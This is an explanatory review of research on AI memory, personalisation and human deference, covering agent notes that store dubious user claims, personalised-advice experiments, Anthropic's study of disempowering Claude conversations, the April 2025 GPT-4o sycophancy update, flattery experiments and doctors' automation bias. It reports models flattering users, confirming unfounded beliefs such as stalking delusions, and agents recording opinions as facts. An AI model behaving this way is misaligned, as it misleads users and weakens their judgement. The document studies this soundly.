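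Notes can also correct a model's mistakes. On science questions where the user was right and GPT-5.2 was at first wrong, notes led it to the right answer 38% to 43% of the time, about as often as the full conversation did. Memory made no difference on a set of maths questions that the model nearly always got right. A user's beliefs seem to influence the model most when it is unsure, which is also when the user most needs an independent answer.

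### Agents that write their own notes

Some AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, keep notes in files that they write and reread. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who insists that it is never right to throw things away and that people should catalogue and store everything, which the user calls "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this preference in its user profile. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent writes a guide that still tells the client to catalogue every item.

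To measure how often this happens, Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models in two agent programs. Each task began with a five-message chat in which the user made a dubious claim. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and asked three new questions. Answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Because a model can reach the user's view without any note, the effect of saving the claim is closer to the difference of 32.5 percentage points.

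The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were most likely to accept anyway. But the gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. Even when the new questions came from a different field, answers relied on the claim 43.4% of the time if the agent had saved it and 17.8% if it hadn't.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent's saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, presenting it as a stable preference, a fact or a standard procedure. In 25% of runs, the note didn't mention that the claim came from the user, so a model that reads the note later can't tell that the claim was only someone's opinion.

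Newer models did much better overall. In one of the two programs, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Across the four model families with newer versions, reliance on the claim fell from 75.9% to 40.8% of runs with a saved note, and from 47.3% to 16.8% of runs without one. Mao and colleagues point out that a saved note now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4, up from 1.6. But the gap between the two rates shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points, so notes haven't become more harmful in absolute terms.

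### Which fixes work?

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, using GPT-5.2. One added a warning that the notes might contain misconceptions, another made Mem0 take notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's, and the third replaced the notes with a summary of the conversation of about the same length. They also checked how well the model could still recall facts from long conversations.

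| | Switched, science | Switched, moral | Recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 7.8% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning added | 5.8% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 5.6% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of notes | 4.7% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and didn't harm recall, but the moral rate was still twice the 6.1% that GPT-5.2 had with the full conversation. This simple version also had no way to update an old summary when the user's circumstances changed.

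Mao and colleagues tested their fixes on one model, MiniMax-M3. In one of the two agent programs, answers to new questions from the same field as the claim relied on it 36.3% of the time without a fix. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified cut this to 27.8%, the largest drop. That instruction resembles the warning that worked least well for Bensal and colleagues, so the best fix may depend on the model and the task. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how much the instruction reduced useful personalisation.

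A strong instruction not to save the claim also helped, cutting the share of runs with a saved note from 22.8% to 14.2% and overall failures from 35.3% to 29.3%. Saving fewer notes can't explain the whole drop in failures. If each note raises the chance of failure by 32.5 percentage points, 8.6 fewer notes per 100 runs should prevent about three failures, but the instruction prevented six. It probably also made the model less likely to accept the claim.

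Users can correct their own mistakes, but this works better before the system has stored them. In Bensal and colleagues' test, admitting the mistake worked very well because the user did it before the system made its notes. In Mao and colleagues' test, the user took the claim back after the agent had saved it, and failures fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered them to 30.3%. Someone who later realises she was wrong should therefore have the stored note changed as well as telling the assistant.

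## Do people defer more to an AI that knows them?

Memory can make a model agree more with its user, but that doesn't show that the user follows the model's advice more. Four experiments have compared people using an AI that knew something about them with people using one that didn't. One found that personal details made people slightly more likely to act on the AI's advice. The other three found no clear overall increase in reliance, and in one, mentioning the user's background sometimes made the AI less persuasive.

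### Advice on people's own problems

The experiment that found an effect came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Beforehand, they gave details such as their age, filled in well-being questionnaires and answered 16 questions about the area they had chosen. The researchers put this information into the model's instructions for half of the people seeking advice. For the other half, the model started with no information about them, though they could tell it whatever they liked.

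Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people with the personalised model said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The estimate of this 4.1-point difference is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The researchers also tried instructions that stressed safety and others that asked for specific, practical advice. Neither made a detectable difference to how many people followed the advice.

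An experiment would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and this one had just under 1,000. When an experiment is too small to detect an effect reliably, a statistically significant result tends to be an overestimate. Luettgau and colleagues suggest, however, that the effect could be larger in everyday use, because a commercial assistant may draw on hundreds of past conversations.

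It is also unclear whether the personal details made people more deferential or just made the advice better. Luettgau and colleagues think the details probably helped the model tailor its advice to the user. For example, someone with a bad knee is more likely to follow an exercise plan that leaves out running. The personalised model didn't give noticeably more advice, so the amount of advice can't explain the difference. People who followed the advice were more likely to say it had made them feel better, and this link was slightly stronger when the advice was personalised.

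If the personalised advice was better, people were right to follow it more often. The researchers didn't plant any mistakes, and a filter replaced replies that looked harmful before anyone saw them, so the experiment measured how much people relied on the advice but not whether they relied on it too much.

Most people followed the advice, and personalisation made comparatively little difference. Across all the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed it, as did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted with the model about their hobbies. These figures depend on people's memory and honesty, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That would inflate the figures for every group, but it would create a difference between groups only if one felt more pressure to please.

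People also followed advice more than 60% of the time when the stakes were high or very high. The researchers had a model rate the stakes by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each conversation's main piece of advice was. Among people who described their own problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

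That conclusion goes a little too far. The experiment didn't measure whether people checked the advice, so they may have examined high-stakes advice more carefully and found it sound. Most participants also brought fairly minor problems, so "high stakes" is relative. And the estimates suggested that people followed advice less when the stakes were higher, although the difference could have been due to chance.

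### When only the framing is personal

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) kept an AI's arguments the same and personalised only how it explained them, to separate the effect of a more appealing presentation from that of better advice. In the study, 407 people in the UK read about Harborview, a fictional city considering an automatic flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

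The participants then questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4 and gave their decision and rating again. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Every version of the assistant used the same prewritten counterarguments. The personalised versions also said "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and drew analogies from that field. Separately, the researchers made some versions warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and kept the others neutral.

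| Assistant | Switched from approving the budget to rejecting it | Average fall in confidence in the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not personalised | 60.3% | 11.5 points |
| Neutral, personalised | 54.2% | 4.4 points |
| Warm, not personalised | 57.5% | 4.0 points |
| Warm, personalised | 56.4% | 8.2 points |

The percentages cover only the 291 people who approved the budget at first. Across the warm and neutral versions, 55% of them switched after talking to a personalised assistant and 59% after talking to a non-personalised one. With so few people, the true effect of personalisation could be anything from a 15-point decrease to an 8-point increase, so the experiment doesn't rule out a four-point increase like the one Luettgau and colleagues found.

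The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Personal references made the neutral assistant less persuasive by about seven points. They seemed to make the warm assistant more persuasive, but that difference could have been due to chance. On average across the two tones, personal references had no clear effect.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them directly. The personal references added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget, so they may have diluted the argument. They may also have looked like a sales technique or clashed with the neutral tone. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the warm assistant's answers grew by the same amount without becoming less persuasive.

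The paper also concludes that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert, but the experiment wasn't a fair test of that. The assistant always had the last word, could answer questions, and ended its answers by encouraging participants to re-evaluate the budget. The experts gave only a written assessment and couldn't reply. A person making the same arguments might have changed just as many minds. Some participants may also have weighed the arguments and found them convincing, which isn't deference. Because the researchers invented a scenario with no correct answer, they couldn't tell whether the people who switched had made a mistake.

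### Good and bad suggestions

A Google DeepMind experiment did include some bad suggestions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 992 people who discussed their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, with a different topic each day, such as personal boundaries or forgiveness.

The control group's AI started afresh every day. The memory group's AI received a running summary of earlier conversations, and the survey group's AI received a profile based on a long questionnaire that participants had filled in before the study, covering their personality, politics, values, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers told both personalised models to be subtle, for example by recommending the library as a good, quiet place to study without mentioning that the user likes quiet places. Participants in both groups still found the AI clearly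 more personalised than the control group did.

After the last conversation, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected to earn 10 cents for each use that was physically possible, plus $2 if every use on their list was possible. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Half were plausible, such as resetting a router, and half were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

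Neither personalised group accepted detectably more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Taken at face value, this is encouraging, because memory made people more willing to accept good suggestions but not bad ones.

The evidence for that is weak, though. The result for plausible suggestions was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct it for multiple comparisons. The result for impossible ones is compatible with anything from about 0.3 fewer to 0.5 more, so memory could have increased the two kinds equally. Some of the "impossible" suggestions also work. A magnetised steel paperclip can serve as a compass needle, and people pick locks with paperclips. Someone who knew this would be counted as over-relying.

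Everyone also got the same suggestions, so the task tested whether trust built up in conversations about relationships carries over to an unrelated puzzle. It couldn't test whether people accept bad advice about their marriage because the AI remembers their husband's name and last week's argument.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants every day whether they would act on the AI's advice, on a seven-point scale. On the first day, the memory and survey groups scored 0.34 and 0.39 points lower than the control group, respectively. The researchers suggest that people may resist advice from a model that seems to know them before they have built any rapport.

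That can't explain the memory group's result, because on the first day the AI had nothing to remember. The researchers point out in a footnote that the two personalised models also had different instructions from the control model. For example, the personalised instructions printed in the paper ask the model to match the user's tone, while the control instructions don't. So at least some of the first-day difference probably came from the instructions rather than anything the AI knew.

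By the fifth day, the gap had shrunk by about half in the survey group but showed no clear change in the memory group. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone later acted on the advice.

### Does repeated use matter more than memory?

In all three groups in DeepMind's study, people felt closer to the AI over the five days and found it more competent and useful. They also became more willing to act on its advice. In the control group, whose AI remembered nothing from previous days, this willingness rose by about 0.3 points, roughly the size of the first-day gap between the groups. Neither form of personalisation made closeness, perceived competence or perceived usefulness rise detectably faster.

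Repeated use may not be the only reason for the rise. The topics began with what people value in a relationship and ended with planning a difficult conversation, which is better suited to practical advice. If everyone got the topics in that order, people may have become more willing to act on the advice because the later advice was easier to act on. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of people who dropped out after the first session, and some of them may have liked the AI less.

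A longer experiment suggests that the early rise doesn't always last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults for short conversations with an AI every weekday for four weeks. They used an older model, Llama 3.1, and altered its internal activity to make it more or less friendly. Half of the participants talked about emotional and personal matters, and the rest debated government policy.

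Over the four weeks, people's feeling of being understood by the AI fell by an average of 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. Their sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week, and much of that rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Attachment to an AI can therefore grow while people feel less understood by it. The results may differ from DeepMind's because this study was longer, or because it used different questions and a different model.

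Kirk and colleagues also tested memory by giving the AI summaries of its earlier conversations with half of the participants and instructions to use them. These participants averaged 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, compared with 33.0 for the others. Memory made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the AI. It did move their view of the AI about three points from "tool" towards "friend", and made AI assistants in general seem about 4.5 points more conscious.

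What people talked about mattered more for reliance. Each week, participants rated two statements: that they had used the AI's information or acted on its advice, and that they wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. People who talked about emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on average than those who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. These ratings only partly measure deference, because someone can want to talk to an AI every evening without accepting what it tells them, and a policy debate gives people little advice to follow.

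The study included weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, which would show the AI's influence more directly. Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

### Do people become less comfortable with human advisers?

People who get used to asking an AI for advice might stop asking friends or professionals, who could catch its mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the five days how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert such as a therapist. Afterwards, people in the control group were more comfortable with the chatbot than with any of the human advisers, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier answers. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 1.26 points for acquaintances, 0.66 for experts and 0.62 for friends.

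The paper describes this as a fall in comfort with human advisers in the control and memory groups, but the same gap could appear if people had become more comfortable with the chatbot. The chatbot question also changed from one that gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples before the study to one about the AI participants had been talking to for five days. People could rate a familiar chatbot more highly without thinking any less of their friends. No group went without AI for the week, so the experiment can't show what would have happened anyway.

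In the survey group, the gap between the chatbot and experts was 0.30 points smaller than in the control group. The gap between the chatbot and friends was 0.25 points smaller, but that could have been due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI working from a profile seems like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and can more easily replace one. But they also found that the memory group felt no closer to the AI than the others did, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

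Personalisation also didn't make people more favourable towards AI advice in general. At the end of the study, both personalised groups agreed slightly less than the control group that it is acceptable to seek advice from AI. The difference was 0.22 points for the memory group and 0.15 for the survey group.

### Being known and feeling known

Personalisation looks better in surveys than in these experiments. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used language models for emotional support. People who found their assistant more personalised also trusted it more.

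Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that personalisation drives trust, but they surveyed people only once, so they can't show which came first. Someone who already trusts an assistant may judge its answers more generously and see them as tailored to her. She may also tell it more about herself, which would make its answers fit her better.

A friendly manner could produce both the trust and the impression of being known. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people whose AI had no memory rated it about 13 points more personalised if it was friendly than if it was colder. Friendliness also raised scores for feeling understood by about 10 points and for reliance by 2.7 points. An assistant may therefore seem to know its users, and gain their trust, without knowing much about them. This might also explain why adding memory changed so little, since a friendly AI without it already gave some of the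 same impression.

### Why do the results differ?

The most likely explanation is that the personal information was more useful in some experiments than in others. Luettgau and colleagues gave the model answers to 16 questions about the area in which the user wanted help. In the DeepMind study, the topic changed every day, so notes from a conversation about forgiveness might not help much with the next day's problem. The survey profile included much that had little to do with relationships, such as the user's politics. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the participant's job was irrelevant to how much Harborview should spend. If this is right, personal information increases reliance mainly when it improves the advice, or at least makes it seem to fit.

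Kirk and colleagues' results fit this less well, because memories of earlier conversations should have been useful to people discussing their own problems. But participants could choose from 25 topics, and many may have picked a new one each day.

The experiments also differed in whether they measured people's intentions at the end of a conversation or their reported actions over the next few weeks. Acting on advice takes more effort than saying you will, and advice that suits a person's circumstances is easier to carry out, so personalisation could change what people do without changing what they intend. However, people reported their actions from memory, and they may have found it easier to remember advice that mentioned their own situation.

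The results conflict less than they seem to. The smaller experiments could easily have missed an effect of four percentage points, but were less likely to miss one several times that size. Experiments on personalised political messages have produced similarly mixed results.

### Months of memory in a real product

None of these experiments tested the memory feature of a commercial assistant. The researchers wrote their own instructions for using the personal information, and DeepMind's first-day result suggests that such instructions can matter even when there is nothing to remember. The longest experiment lasted four weeks, while a person who has used one assistant for two years may have told it about a divorce, a diagnosis and three job changes.

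Longer use could increase reliance. In the DeepMind study, the number of personal details people shared grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although both groups rated their conversations as equally intimate. If that continues, an assistant with memory will learn more about its users and give advice that fits them better, and they will share more details in return. Users will also see more of the assistant's successes, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, seeing successes made people easier to mislead.

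But memory could also make people defer less. If an assistant keeps bringing up an old illness, or recommends restaurants near a former partner's flat, its user can recognise the mistake without any expertise because she knows her own life. That might make her more careful about its other answers.

A company could test this by turning memory off for a random selection of willing users and comparing them with everyone else after six months. To measure over-reliance, it would also need to test how both groups respond to wrong advice.

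## Do people hand over their judgement in everyday use?

Some people do, but clear cases are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Depending on the measure, between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 6,000 conversations were severe cases. Milder cases were far more common, especially when people asked about relationships or health.

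### Beliefs, values and decisions

The researchers call a person disempowered if her beliefs about her situation are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what she did afterwards, so the researchers measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it.

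The measure of distorted beliefs covers conversations in which the assistant confirms or invents unfounded claims. For example, some users thought that colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches as proof. The measure of delegated value judgements covers users who let the assistant decide what is right or who is to blame, such as someone who asks whether her partner is manipulative and accepts the answer. The last measure covers personal decisions that users handed over to the assistant. Some had Claude write their messages to the person they were dating, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before sending.

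Users defer to Claude when they let it make their value judgements or decisions, but distorted beliefs often don't involve deference, because the user typically brought the belief to the conversation and Claude agreed with it.

AI models rather than people read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure and described what happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length. The researchers worked from these summaries and ratings.

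| Approximate share of conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Outsourced personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These figures come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. Outsourced decisions are the rarest severe problem but the most common moderate one, partly because a "severe" rating required someone to hand over many decisions in different parts of life. The moderate rate is probably a better guide to everyday delegation, although it includes some cases that hardly count as giving up control of one's life, such as a group of people who had Claude write whole news articles to post online.

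The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. To check the ratings, one person rated a separate set of conversations, and Opus came within one level of that person's rating more than 95% of the time. By that standard, the two agreed even when Opus rated a moderate case as severe. The check also used only 350 ratings across seven measures, too few to reveal rare false alarms. If Opus wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of the severe cases it found would be false alarms.

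Ratings varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one measure, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

None of these rates measures how many people are affected, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year, and severe distortion of beliefs occurs in 1 of every 1,300 conversations. If those cases were spread randomly across users, about a third of users would experience at least one a year. If they instead made up half of each affected user's conversations, only about 1 user in 650 would be affected. The truth is probably closer to the second figure, since people in a crisis or with a fixed belief tend to return to the subject.

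### Asking an assistant for permission

Sharma and colleagues also looked for what they call authority projection, in which a user treats the assistant as a superior whose judgement overrides their own. Severe cases made up about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Some users addressed Claude as "Master", "Daddy" or a goddess, and asked permission to do ordinary things ("may I sleep now"). Others told it "you know better than me" about money or relationships.

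More often, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor, which may be as ordinary as deferring to a good accountant. Many users with a moderate rating still pushed back on its advice or corrected its mistakes.

Some of the severe cases were probably role-play. The summaries mention it, and some of the conversations only had lines such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code. Opus also flagged conversations in which the *user* was the master and made Claude play the servant. Authority projection was the only problem the researchers measured in which severe cases were more common than moderate ones. Role-play could explain this, because people playing a part use extreme language without giving up any real decisions.

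Conversations with more authority projection, where users treated the assistant as a superior, more often contained signs that users had acted on a distorted belief or a borrowed decision. This would be expected if treating an assistant as a superior makes people follow it. But the same model rated both authority projection and signs of action from the same transcript, so a user's submissive tone could have influenced both ratings.

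### Did it become more common?

The share of conversations classified as moderate or severe rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so this trend comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and what they choose to rate can change.

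Such a change could cause a rise by itself. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are potential cases of disempowerment and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If better models eliminate 400 of those complaints, the same 40 cases make up 6.7% of the remaining 600 conversations instead of 4% of the original 1,000, even though nobody is deferring more.

People also talked to Claude more about relationships and other risky topics, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in an assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. New models could also have contributed, since the increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months instead of jumping on the release date. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute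 it to any one cause.

### What users approve of

On all three measures, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or carried out its decisions. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

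The low ratings partly result from the method. The researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of these cases, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't found out it was false. Like the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never learned the right answers, they had little reason to lose trust in their adviser.

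Ratings alone can't show that people liked these conversations *because* Claude took over their judgement, since they might have rated a more cautious answer just as highly. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to get one kind of answer or the other.

### Flattery after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel that readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with GPT-4o in an eight-round chat.

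After discussing a real quarrel, people whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose AI did not. They were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also trusted the AI 8–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgement were two to three times as large in the first experiment, which used imagined quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

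In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed person, but its flattery influenced them about as much. A friendlier tone didn't change the flattery's effect on their judgement either.

A person who accepts flattery of this kind becomes surer of her own judgement, rather than adopting someone else's, because she thinks an impartial adviser has checked it. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants thought the flattering and critical AIs were equally objective. Flattery can be hard to spot because models often phrase it in neutral, academic language. When a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, one model called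 this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. In the real quarrels, nobody else had judged who was at fault, so some people may have been right not to apologise.

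Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare flattery with neutrality. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did. This suggests that criticism produced part of Cheng and colleagues' result. The evidence isn't conclusive, because blame and perspective-taking aren't the same as willingness to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. If so, comparing flattery with neutrality would understate the effect of flattery.

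The evidence that people like flattery is stronger. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a separate three-week study, people who used the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who used a neutral one. Flattery may therefore increase deference too, although nobody checked whether participants acted on the advice.

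### When approval trains the model

User approval matters because developers use it to train models. In a common method, people rate or compare answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict which answers they will like. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly on the preference model. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them or decide for them, this training can make the assistant produce such answers more often.

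In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

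The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Memory may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Because the company changed several things at once, it can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Users' approval also helped the update get past OpenAI's checks. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust a small group of users who had tried it and seemed to like it. The company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users like the model.

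Training on preferences doesn't necessarily have this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model that had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. They used 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set didn't substantially change the share of answers that took over the user's judgement, so the model neither strongly favoured such answers nor discouraged them.

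Developers can also train directly against sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. The overall rate was 18% when users argued and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations in which users pushed back in similar ways. When tested on continuing real conversations about relationships in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other changes to the model may have contributed.

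An AI assistant can make people's decisions for them even if it doesn't flatter them. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users often asked Claude "what should I do?" or told it to write a message for them, and Claude did what they asked.

### When is deference a loss?

Sharma and colleagues define deference as harmful only when it leads someone to hold false beliefs or values that aren't their own, or to act in ways that don't fit their values. Children, for example, rightly defer to their parents. Losing a skill isn't necessarily harmful either. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants.

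This definition is sensible but hard to apply to a transcript. When Claude tells a woman that her husband is abusive, it may be endorsing an unfair account or helping her recognise a real danger. A model can't distinguish the two from her account alone, so some of the conversations it flagged may have helped the user. The researchers also found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They could detect these cases only when the user revealed them in the same conversation, so they would have missed someone who regretted a message a month later.

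The study also covers only one company's users. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the possible scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of which would involve severe distortion of beliefs. This figure assumes that the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users. The researchers expect rates to vary substantially between companies, and have published their instructions for rating conversations so that others can compare them.

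Good advice could also slowly weaken a person's judgement, and ratings of single conversations would miss it. Suppose a new manager asks Claude every week how to handle disagreements in her team. The advice is sound and fits her values, so each conversation looks harmless. After two years, she may have learned a lot from it and need it less, or she may never have practised settling a disagreement herself. Her transcripts could look much the same either way, and the difference might only show when she has to deal with an argument in a meeting and has no time to ask.

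## What happens when patients and doctors rely on AI?

Doctors often follow bad medical advice from AI, even though they are better placed than most people to spot it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to judge a chatbot's answers critically.

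Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

Three doctors then graded the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. The scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

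These averages understate the harm from each wrong recommendation, because half of the cases had no planted error. If the whole 14-point drop came from the three cases with errors, physicians' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop among those who did may have been closer to 40 points.

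Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether a flawed assistant is worse than none. They also can't show whether the 20-hour training course helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The training was not enough to protect these physicians, and a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried adding a nudge.

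Doctors may be misled as easily by each other as by AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

People also can't tell whether the AI helped them from how an exchange felt. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change.

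### When doctors ignore good advice

Physicians can also underuse an AI that diagnoses better than they do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and ordinary reference sources and 74% for those with the reference sources alone, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a physician who copied its answers would probably have scored higher than most of the others.

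Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the study didn't test these explanations. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' work on patient-care tasks.

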